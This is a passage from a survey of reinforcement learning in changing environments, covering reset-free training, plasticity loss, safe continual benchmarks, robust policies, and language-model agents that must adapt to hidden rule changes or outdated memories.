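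They also ran SAC on two simpler tasks while making resets rarer. A running robot got much worse, but mostly recovered when the algorithm cut its chain of value estimates every 1,000 steps. The same fix failed for a simulated fish that had to reach targets. The runner can keep improving its gait on an endless plane, whereas the fish has to undo each success before it can practise again.

Training with few resets can also make a policy less sensitive to where it starts. When the mug task started from random positions instead of the usual ones, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37% of its performance. FBRL lost 14% and VaPRL 2%, probably because they had practised from a wider range of positions.

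### When a moving world helps

With few resets and rare rewards, an agent can stay stuck in one part of its environment for its whole life. In *Ecological Reinforcement Learning*, Co-Reyes, Sanjeev and colleagues (2020) studied which properties of an environment prevent this. Their agents lived in small grid worlds with no resets and received 100 points only when they finished a task, such as catching a deer or combining lettuce and carrots into a salad. They varied how much the environment changed independently of the agent, for example by adjusting the probability that a deer moved to a random neighbouring square. They always tested the agents in the original static version.

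In a still world, the salad-making agent solved none of the test tasks without resets and 12% with them. In a world that moved by itself, it solved 70% without resets and 95% with them. A moving world brings the agent into new situations even when it acts badly, which partly replaces the missing resets. Too much movement hurt performance, with a movement probability of 0.5 giving worse results than 0.1.

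The odds of movement stayed the same throughout training, so these worlds were stochastic but stationary. The experiment shows that randomness can help an agent find rare rewards, but this may not hold for drift, which also makes old data misleading.

A second experiment did change conditions over time. At first, the hunting world contained easy deer that walked towards the agent, and once the agent had eaten those, only the fleeing ones were left. Agents trained this way did better in the original world than agents that received extra rewards for getting closer to the goal. But the change helped because it went from easy to hard, and there is no reason to expect a market or a worn battery to change in that order.

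### What the benchmarks cover

The table brings together what each design announces.

| Benchmark | What changes | What the agent is told | Resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continual World | The arm's task | The boundary and the task's identity | Every episode |
| CORA | The game or chore | Depends on the learning method | Every episode |
| EARL | Nothing | Its goal | Every 100,000 to 400,000 steps |
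| Jelly Bean World, reversing rewards | Which items are worth collecting | Nothing | None |
| AgarCL, full game | The state of the game and its opponents | Nothing | None, but the agent respawns |
| MORPHEUS | The business's operating conditions | No explicit task labels | None |

Meinert and colleagues list ten properties that a long-lived agent should have, including retaining skills, assigning credit over long delays and coordinating several plans. No evaluation they reviewed shows a single agent with all the properties observable in behaviour while also meeting the three conditions. Good results on separate benchmarks don't fill this gap, because the agent that remembers well in one test may not be the one that plans well in another.

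They call their list opinionated, and the gap depends partly on how many properties they chose to include. They propose a small game in which the agent collects coloured beans, and the colour of each flavour changes from region to region without warning. One kind of bean makes the agent lose water some time after eating it. They have published the rules and a version for human players, but no results for agents.

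### Loss of plasticity

An agent that learns for a long time can suffer catastrophic forgetting or the opposite failure, loss of plasticity, in which earlier learning leaves the network less able to learn anything new. Its performance on old tasks can also drop sharply at a task switch and then recover, a temporary failure called the stability gap. A test right after the switch would make this drop look like forgetting.

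Training can damage a network in several ways. Many networks consist of units that output max(0, wx + b), where x is the input and w and b are learned. If training pushes one unit to w = 2 and b = −5 while its inputs lie between 0 and 1, its output is always 0. Small changes to w or b don't affect that output, so training stops adjusting them and the unit stays dead. Weights can also grow so large that normal updates hardly matter. An update of 0.001 changes a weight of 0.1 by 1%, but a weight of 10 by only 0.01%. Units may also come to compute nearly the same thing, which leaves the network with fewer distinct features. Reinforcement learning makes these problems more likely even in a fixed environment, because the values the network is trained to predict change whenever the policy does.

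A low score on a new task could come from lost plasticity or from a harder task. Researchers can tell the two causes apart by training a fresh network on the same task. The next table shows invented scores for an agent that learns ten tasks in a row and has only one problem.

| Test | Forgetting | Lost plasticity | Harder task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1, just after learning it | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| Task 1, after nine more tasks | 30 | 80 | 80 |
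| Task 10, same network | 80 | 40 | 40 |
| Task 10, fresh network | 80 | 80 | 40 |

This test is harder to interpret in reinforcement learning than in image classification, because each network collects its own data. An old network may do badly because the behavior it has already learned leads it away from the reward. Training both networks on the same recorded data would remove that difference. Learned behavior can also help, as in an experiment by Wołczyk and colleagues, described by Meinert and colleagues, in which SAC started each new task by exploring with policies from earlier tasks instead of at random. This improved transfer on average, though not for every pair of tasks.

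Some remedies for forgetting reduce plasticity on purpose. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds a penalty for changing weights that mattered to an earlier task:

loss = loss on the new task + Σ (λ/2) Fᵢ (θᵢ − θᵢ*)²

θᵢ is a weight, θᵢ* is its value after the earlier task, Fᵢ estimates its importance to that task, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the new task's loss is (θ − 1)² and each old task adds a penalty of θ². The best value for the new task is 1, but after one old task the weight settles at 1/2, and after five at 1/6. A network trained this way will look stiff in the test above even if all its units are healthy.

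Most remedies for lost plasticity partly return the network to its freshly initialized state. ReDo resets dormant units, Continual Backprop steadily replaces a small share of the least useful units, and Shrink and Perturb scales down all the weights and adds noise. *The Cell Must Go On* tried all three in AgarCL without strong results, but it used standard hyperparameters, so tuned versions might do better.

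Results in the *Forager* grid world were more encouraging. Meinert and colleagues report that such remedies preserved the agents' ability to learn there, and that adding a recurrent network or a trace of recent rewards helped further by recovering information missing from the current view. Missing information may also partly explain the results in AgarCL, where much of the world is out of sight, because an agent can lack the information it needs even when its network still learns well. The 2024 tests of layer normalisation described earlier also gave opposite results in different environments, so on this evidence no remedy works everywhere.

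*Balancing Plasticity and Stability with Fast and Slow Successor Features* suggests that abrupt task switches may demand more plasticity than the gradual drift found in most real settings. If so, rankings on task sequences with such switches may favour methods that learn fast over methods that remember well.

### Damaged robots with safety limits

*Safe Continual Reinforcement Learning in Non-stationary Environments* presents three benchmarks that test how well agents adapt to change while avoiding unsafe behaviour. In two of them, a simulated running robot (a two-legged "cheetah" or a four-legged "ant") loses legs and gets them back, with a change every million steps. The cheetah goes through eight stages: intact, no back leg, intact, no front leg, no back leg, intact, no front leg, intact. Every condition returns at least once, so the sequence tests memory as well as adaptation. The robot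 earns reward for running forward and incurs a cost for each step above a speed limit, which is 3.21 metres per second for the cheetah.

In the third benchmark, a robot arm closes a tap, pushes a button and closes a drawer, then repeats the three tasks. A coffee mug stands in the way, and the cost is the mug's tilt in degrees. All three benchmarks signal task changes to the agent. The safety limits are soft, so breaking one adds to the cost but doesn't end the episode.

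The researchers ran eight methods with five seeds each, and the table shows five of the methods. CPO and CPPO-PID are designed to respect limits. Safe EWC combines EWC with a reward reduced by five times the cost.

| Method | Cheetah: reward | Cheetah: forgetting | Cheetah: cost | Arm: success | Arm: forgetting | Arm: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 2,079 | 0.242 | 7,368 | 89% | 0.440 | 112,210 |
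| PPO with EWC | 2,037 | 0.242 | 6,423 | 88% | 0.366 | 130,253 |
| CPO | 1,536 | 0.588 | 496 | 85% | 0.560 | 68,818 |
| CPPO-PID | 1,488 | 0.242 | 577 | 1% | −0.618 | 18,057 |
| Safe EWC | 1,631 | 0.180 | 393 | 14% | 0.070 | 25,014 |

On the cheetah, Safe EWC does well on all three measures but earns about a fifth less reward than PPO. Some of that loss is unavoidable, because running faster earns more reward but also breaks the limit. On the arm, the methods that learned the tasks tipped the mug, while the cautious ones hardly learned anything, so their low forgetting scores mean little. The costs are also very uncertain. On the arm, the standard deviation of PPO's cost is more than twice the mean.

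The conflict is clearest when the task switches. CPO's cost jumped when the arm moved from the tap to the button, although the rule about the mug stayed the same, and it jumped again when the button task came up a second time. Safe EWC avoided these jumps but succeeded far less often. An agent can therefore lose safe behavior when only its goal changes, and a benchmark that reports only average reward wouldn't show this.

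The researchers also tried adding the cost penalty to the network's training loss instead of the reward. The cost rose to 6,423, and they suggest that the penalty was too weak against the other terms. But the results, including the standard deviations, match those of PPO with EWC to the last digit. This suggests that the penalty had no effect, probably because a cost measured by the simulator is constant with respect to the network's weights and so contributes no gradient.

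### The dispute over what to measure

Bowling and Elelimy argue that most benchmarks are designed around the wrong goal. In their view, four habits reinforce one another: modelling tasks as MDPs, looking for an optimal policy, scoring agents by expected return and testing them in episodes. If a fixed policy is optimal, an agent that has found it can stop learning. They want benchmarks that never reset and never show the agent the full state.

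The argument often rests on the big world hypothesis of Javed and Sutton, which holds that in many problems the environment is vastly larger than the agent. An agent too small to represent the world will see it change unpredictably even if the world's rules are fixed, just as the can-collecting robot sees drift in a battery whose age it can't observe. In *The Need for a Big World Simulator*, Kumar, Jeon and colleagues (2024) object that existing synthetic benchmarks have unnatural changes and don't really make the world bigger than the agent.

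Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position: Deployed Reinforcement Learning should be Continual* that an agent that can't be optimal but still receives a reward signal after release should keep learning from it. They accept that a solved game such as checkers doesn't need this. One of their examples is Cursor Tab, a tool that suggests code edits and retrains on its users' reactions every 1.5 to 2 hours. It showed 21% fewer suggestions and users accepted a 28% larger share of them, so they accepted about as many as before, with fewer interruptions. These figures don't show how much of the gain came from frequent updates, which would take a comparison with the same model left unchanged.

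*On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) contrasts the big world hypothesis with the platonic representation hypothesis of Huh and colleagues. If the platonic representation hypothesis is right, training in rich enough simulations should converge on the process that generates reality, and the trained agent would transfer to the real world without further learning. The paper leaves the question open and notes that the real world can't be fully simulated today.

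The main argument for controlled task sequences is that they make it easier to tell why an agent succeeds or fails. *Benchmarking World Models for Continual Learning on Compositional Tasks* (2026) isolates one possible advantage, the reuse of a learned model of the environment. A robot arm first learns simple skills and then faces tasks that combine them, and the benchmark measures whether the model helps the arm learn the new tasks faster without losing the old skills. In AgarCL, by contrast, an agent with a good world model might still score badly because it explores poorly or can't see enough. Meinert and colleagues argue more generally that an agent's score in a rich persistent world, whether high or low, doesn't show which ability was responsible.

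The stronger objection to task sequences is that they give the agent announced boundaries and resets. An agent in a warehouse or an advertising market won't have these, so a method that depends on them may fail there, however well it scores on the benchmark. But a designer can remove the announcements from a sequence and keep its other controls. The big world hypothesis can also be tested in a controlled simulator. It concerns the size of the world relative to the agent, so a researcher can make a small simulated world "big" by shrinking the agent's network. If continual learning helps the small network but not a larger one in the same world, the advantage came from the agent's limits and not from changes in the rules.

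## Agents whose weights are fixed when the environment changes

The agents in the last section keep learning while they act. Many others finish training before they are deployed, so their weights are fixed when the environment changes. Such an agent can cope in two ways. It can follow a robust policy, which does acceptably well across a range of conditions without identifying the current ones. It can also use in-context adaptation, inferring the current conditions from recent history and choosing actions to suit them, so its behaviour changes even though its weights don't.

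Suppose the can-collecting robot's β could be anywhere between 0.7 and 0.9. Starting on a high battery, a robot that searches whenever its battery is low can expect a return of 17.6 if β is 0.9, but only 15.1 if β is 0.7. A robot that recharges instead gets 16.9 in both cases, because β only affects searches on a low battery, so recharging is the robust choice. An adaptive robot could get 17.6 with a good battery and 16.9 with a worn one, minus the return it loses on the searches it needs to tell them apart.

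### Robust policies

Methods for robust reinforcement learning look for the policy whose worst case is best:

max over π of [min over P in U of J(π, P)]

A policy whose weights are fixed can be trained to maximise its worst-case return, max_π min_{P∈U} J(π, P), where J(π, P) is the expected return of policy π under transition probabilities P, and U is the set of conditions the policy should withstand. Most methods only approximate this objective. Domain randomisation (DR) draws new physics for every training episode, such as a different gravity or motor strength. Adversarial methods train a second agent to lower the first one's return by pushing the robot or distorting its observations. Methods that learn from a fixed dataset can't vary the environment, so some learn a model of it and train the policy on the model's less favourable predictions.

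In *RobustRLlib*, Chen, Hu and colleagues (2026) put 17 robust algorithms and six standard ones, including PPO and SAC, into one library and tested them in 273 perturbed settings. They froze each policy after training and then changed the task. A score of 0 corresponds roughly to a random policy and 100 to a strong reference policy.

The main comparison covers 14 robust and six standard algorithms in 220 of the settings. In all but eight of these settings, a physical property such as gravity, friction or motor strength takes a new value for the whole episode. Chen and colleagues group the settings into four levels of severity, which for simulated walking robots are changes of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% in either direction. The robust algorithms outscored the standard ones by an average of 10.3 points at the mildest level and 5.1 points at the most severe, and both groups scored lower as the changes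 grew. Narrow training may partly explain why the lead shrank. DR-SAC, which adds domain randomisation to SAC, trained on walking robots with physics within 10% of normal, so the other three levels were outside its training range.

Some of the lead also comes from the standard algorithm that each method extends. Three methods that learn from fixed datasets and generate future steps with a learned model beat the average standard algorithm by 9.8 points. All three extend IQL, which is already strong, and they beat it by only 2.5 points. Compared with the algorithms they extend, the two families of robust algorithms that interact with the environment gained 5.5 and 6.6 points, and the three families that learn from datasets gained between −0.1 and 3.8.

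Another 44 settings, all on a simulated hopping robot, isolate the type of disturbance. Among the algorithms that interact with the environment, DR-SAC did best under changed physics, which it was designed for, and also under delays. ATLA-SA, designed for distorted observations, did best under those and under distorted actions. Chen and colleagues conclude that an algorithm's intended speciality doesn't fully predict where it does well, although both of these algorithms did best in their own. ATLA-SA trained for about 5 million steps, compared with 2 million for the plain PPO that it extends. Its recurrent network also covers the last 100 steps and can infer a lasting disturbance from them, so it isn't purely a robust policy.

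A few of these settings change during the episode. In one, the hopping robot's motors weaken steadily from full strength to 80% over 1,000 steps. In another, their strength cycles between 80% and 120% every 500 steps. In a third, a force of 60 newtons pushes the robot for 12 steps in every 250. The timing of such a change hardly matters for a policy without memory, because at each moment it acts as it would if the motors had always been at that strength. The steady decline is therefore a milder version of the setting where the motors stay at 80% throughout. The speed and timing of a change matter much more for agents that learn or remember.

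The next table shows results under more realistic disturbances. The first three rows cover the strongest algorithm of each kind, ATLA-SA and the dataset method RORL. The last two cover a large robot model that Chen and colleagues trained on demonstrations.

| Disturbance | Task | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Actions delayed by 8 to 16 milliseconds | Hopping robot | Loses about two-thirds of its score |
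| Goal moved by 25 cm | Arm pushing an object | Loses about a quarter |
| Several disturbances at once | Both of these | Less than half of the normal score remains |
| Largest change in gravity | Two arms putting a battery into a mouse | Keeps 95% of normal performance |
| Strongest image blur | Two arms putting a battery into a mouse | Keeps 33% |

Of the individual changes, altered physics lowered scores the most on the first two tasks. Combining the changes was worse than any one alone, so the hopping robot must have kept less than a third of its score. The size of a disturbance again did not predict its effect well. The strongest blur altered the camera image by only 13%, while a change in brightness altered it seven times as much but barely lowered the score.

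An agent can also score highly while behaving unsafely. When a robot arm had to open a drawer under changed physics, PPO with domain randomisation and a safety-constrained method called SPiDR both succeeded in 99.6% of episodes. SPiDR stayed within the limit on joint strain in 84% of episodes, but PPO with domain randomisation never did.

### Training with tools that fail

Domain randomisation helps by exposing the agent to disturbances in training, but some disturbances make the training worse. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents*, trained language models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters on TravelPlanner, a simulator in which an agent plans a trip with six search tools. In some runs they made the tools fail at random, and found that this can noticeably degrade the resulting agent.

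Small failure rates matter in long tasks. In the example runs used for the models' initial training, a successful plan took about nine tool calls. If each call failed independently 10% of the time, 61% of nine-call runs would have at least one failure. A plan passes only if it meets every constraint, so one failed flight search can make a run fail even when the agent's other decisions were good, and the reward then penalises all of them. Randomised gravity causes less of this problem because the agent still sees the results of its actions.

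Sparse feedback reduced performance only slightly in the same study. The largest model passed 60.9% of test tasks with a single pass-or-fail reward at the end of each run, compared with 62.8% when the reward added up partial scores. Training on successful examples had already brought this model's pass rate to 19.7% before reinforcement learning began, so passes were common enough to learn from.

### When the history goes out of date

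An agent that adapts in context has a policy of the form π(a | o, C), where o is the current observation and C is the context, a limited record of past actions, rewards, demonstrations or retrieved memories. Algorithm distillation, for example, builds such an agent by training a network on the complete histories of another learning algorithm. The network learns to continue these histories, including the improvement over time, so it gets better at a new task as its own history grows.

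Run and Ding warn that old records in the context can mislead the agent after a change. Old transitions in a replay buffer have the same effect. If the robot's context contains only ten recent low-battery searches, three of which ended with a flat battery, it estimates β at 0.7 and recharges. If the context also contains 60 searches from when the battery was new, 54 of them successful, the estimate rises to 61/70, or 0.87. That is just above the crossover, so the robot goes back to searching.

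Run and Ding want studies to report stale-context sensitivity, which is how much outdated evidence harms an agent. An experimenter could measure it by putting those 60 old searches in the context of one copy of the robot but not another. The harm is the difference in return between the two copies. This test complements the two described earlier, which bring back old conditions or delete everything recorded before the change.

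### Separating drift from missing evidence

An agent may do badly after a hidden change because the change misled it or because it never had enough evidence about the rules. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for language-model agents that lets researchers turn off each problem separately.

In one episode, the agent plays a production planner who can keep the current order of work, rearrange it, authorise overtime or move the work to another line. The four actions go from the weakest intervention to the strongest. Each case lists eight numbers, and a hidden rule uses three of them to decide which action pays best. The agent knows that the rule belongs to one of four families:

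- Additive: the three numbers count towards a weighted sum.
- Conjunctive: every condition has to hold.
- Disjunctive: any one condition is enough.
- Lexicographic: the rule checks the numbers in a fixed order of priority and stops at the first decisive one.

An episode has 12 batches of eight cases. After batch five, six or seven, the rule changes without notification. Another number replaces one of the three, and the effect of one of the other two reverses. In the planning example, a forecast of a machine's downtime replaces its expected repair time. A rising trend in the line's output favours a weaker intervention before the change and a stronger one after it. The change alters the best action in about half of the cases.

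Before each batch, the agent can submit up to 16 invented cases, called probes, and see what each of the four actions would earn on them. It keeps the probe results. The simulator deletes the finished cases and choices from the agent's history, leaving only the payoffs. A drop in payoffs can therefore show that something has changed, but the agent has to probe to find out what.

Wang and colleagues ran 256 episodes per model. Their main score, calibrated accuracy, gives partial credit for nearly optimal actions, with 0 for random choices and 100 for perfect ones. The table compares the default task with three variants. In the first, the rule never changes. The second and third keep the rule change, but in the second the simulator leaves finished cases in the agent's history, and in the third the agent has to probe before every batch.

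| Model | Default | No rule change | Finished cases kept | Forced probing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 67.3 | – | – | – |
| GPT-6 Sol | 61.9 | 62.5 | 66.6 | 54.0 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 52.9 | 67.6 | 70.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 37.7 | 50.6 | 33.8 | 38.7 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 35.1 | 41.1 | 51.5 | 32.3 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 20.6 | 22.8 | 36.5 | 22.0 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 12.3 | 12.4 | 28.2 | 14.3 |
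| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.1 | 8.7 | 13.8 | 4.1 |

Removing the rule change raised scores by 6.2 points on average, with the largest gain, 14.7 points, for DeepSeek. Keeping the finished cases raised scores by 9.4 points on average. Six of the seven models improved when they kept the finished cases, four of them by more than 15 points. Both averages exclude Qwen3.5-9B. With all seven models, the average gain is 5.3 points from removing the rule change and 10.3 from keeping the finished cases.

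These averages understate the effect of the change, because only the batches after it, about half of the episode, can be affected. A gain of 14.7 points over the whole episode therefore corresponds to a loss of nearly 30 points on the cases after the change. The six models that had learned something lost an average of 26.9 points immediately after the change, and in the last two batches they were still 6.9 to 19.2 points below their earlier level.

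The lowest-scoring models did almost no better when the rule stayed fixed, because they had hardly learned the first rule. GPT-6 Sol also did almost no better, but probably because it made up for the change by investigating more. It used 99 different probes per episode when the rule changed and 57 when it didn't. Probes are free in this benchmark but would cost money in a live advertising account.

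Qwen3.8-27B was the only model that did worse with more evidence. It cut its probes from 42 to 17 and repeated almost none of its earlier probes after the change. Its history then held many finished cases from before the change and few new observations to contradict them, which is the danger Run and Ding describe.

Making the agents probe more didn't help. The average number of different probes across the seven models rose from 43 to 63, and the average score fell by 1.4 points, a difference small enough to be noise. Wang and colleagues suspect that the agents choose uninformative probes, though they didn't measure probe quality directly. They also didn't test a variant that combined a fixed rule with keeping the finished cases, so the results don't show whether the two gains would add up or overlap.

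An agent can still misread the evidence it collects. Wang and colleagues asked the agents to describe the rule just before the change and again at the end. In 36% of episodes, the two descriptions were identical. The agents recovered 34% of the swaps between numbers, but only 11% of the reversals. In the planning example, GPT-6 Sol ran two probes after the change that differed only in the trend in output. The results showed that a rising trend now called for a stronger intervention, but Sol kept its old belief. It then moved a job to another line, which lost 0.33, when the best action was to rearrange the work, which would have earned 0.50.

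### Testing old memories again

Many language-model agents store past experiences outside the network and retrieve the relevant ones before they act. Yin and Du (2026), in *GLOVE*, studied what happens to such a memory when the environment changes. With a memory system called Voyager, GPT-4o completed 85% of its tasks in WebShop, a simulated online store, and none after a change to the site. GLOVE is an add-on that checks the memory in three steps:

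1. After each action, it looks up the stored outcomes of the same action in the same situation.
2. If the new outcome was rare in those records, and this keeps happening, it repeats the action several times.
3. It replaces the old records with the new outcomes.

With this add-on, the same agent completed 90% of its tasks after the change. Step 2 needs only one repeat in a deterministic environment. With two possible outcomes, as in a search on a low battery, Yin and Du's bound requires about 220 repeats to estimate each probability to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. An agent may also be unable to repeat an action, for example after a purchase. GLOVE then hides the contradicted record and waits until the same situation comes up again. On FrozenLake, this delayed recovery from two successive changes to episodes 32 and 54, compared with 26 and 45 when the agent could repeat its actions.

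An agent that keeps only the most recent record of each action can fail to notice when a change is reversed. Yin and Du tested this on FrozenLake with the model Qwen3-30B. The first change made moving down lead into a hole, and the second made it safe again. The agent succeeded in 16 of 20 episodes after the first change and in none after the second. Its latest record of moving down was a fall, so it didn't move down once in 381 actions and never found out that the hole had gone. The robot that always recharges would likewise never find out that it had a new battery. An agent that periodically wiped its memory avoided this problem, but it also lost records that were still correct and succeeded in only five and seven episodes out of 20.

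GLOVE succeeded in 16 and 15. Because its extra tests might seem to give it an unfair advantage, Yin and Du also gave every method the same 310 steps after the first change. GLOVE used 30 of them to test old records and still succeeded 31 times, compared with 18 for the best alternative.

### A second model that watches the robot

A robot's control policy has to act quickly, which leaves little time to work out why an action went wrong. In *RoboThink*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used a separate vision-language model, Claude Opus 5.5, to do this. The model takes camera images and a table of commanded and actual movements as input, then sends the policy a short correction in words, such as to push slightly to the right. Before the tests, the researchers trained the part of the policy that produces movements so that it would follow such corrections. The weights of the policy and the vision-language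 model stay fixed during the tests.

The disturbance is a fixed offset added to every motion command, which pulls the robot's hand off course. In training, the offset stayed the same throughout each episode. In three of the tests, it changed partway through:

| Change during the episode | Policy alone | With the watching model |
|---|---|---|
| The offset reverses | 9% | 71% |
| An offset appears | 74% | 84% |
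| A new random offset replaces the old one | 39% | 72% |

For the reversal, Zhang and colleagues added a sentence to the model's instructions saying that the offset might change. This is a weak form of notification because it gives neither the time nor the size of the change. In tests without any offset, the watching model lowered success from 96% to 89% because it sometimes corrected disturbances that weren't there.

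Feedback here is also far denser than in AdaExploreBench. Every movement shows the gap between where the hand should have gone and where it went, so a reversed offset is visible within the next few movements, long before the task succeeds or fails. The model looks at the robot after each of the first three groups of movements and then after every fourth. Each look takes about 8 seconds, during which both the robot and the scene stay still, so the results don't measure how well the system would work if objects kept moving.
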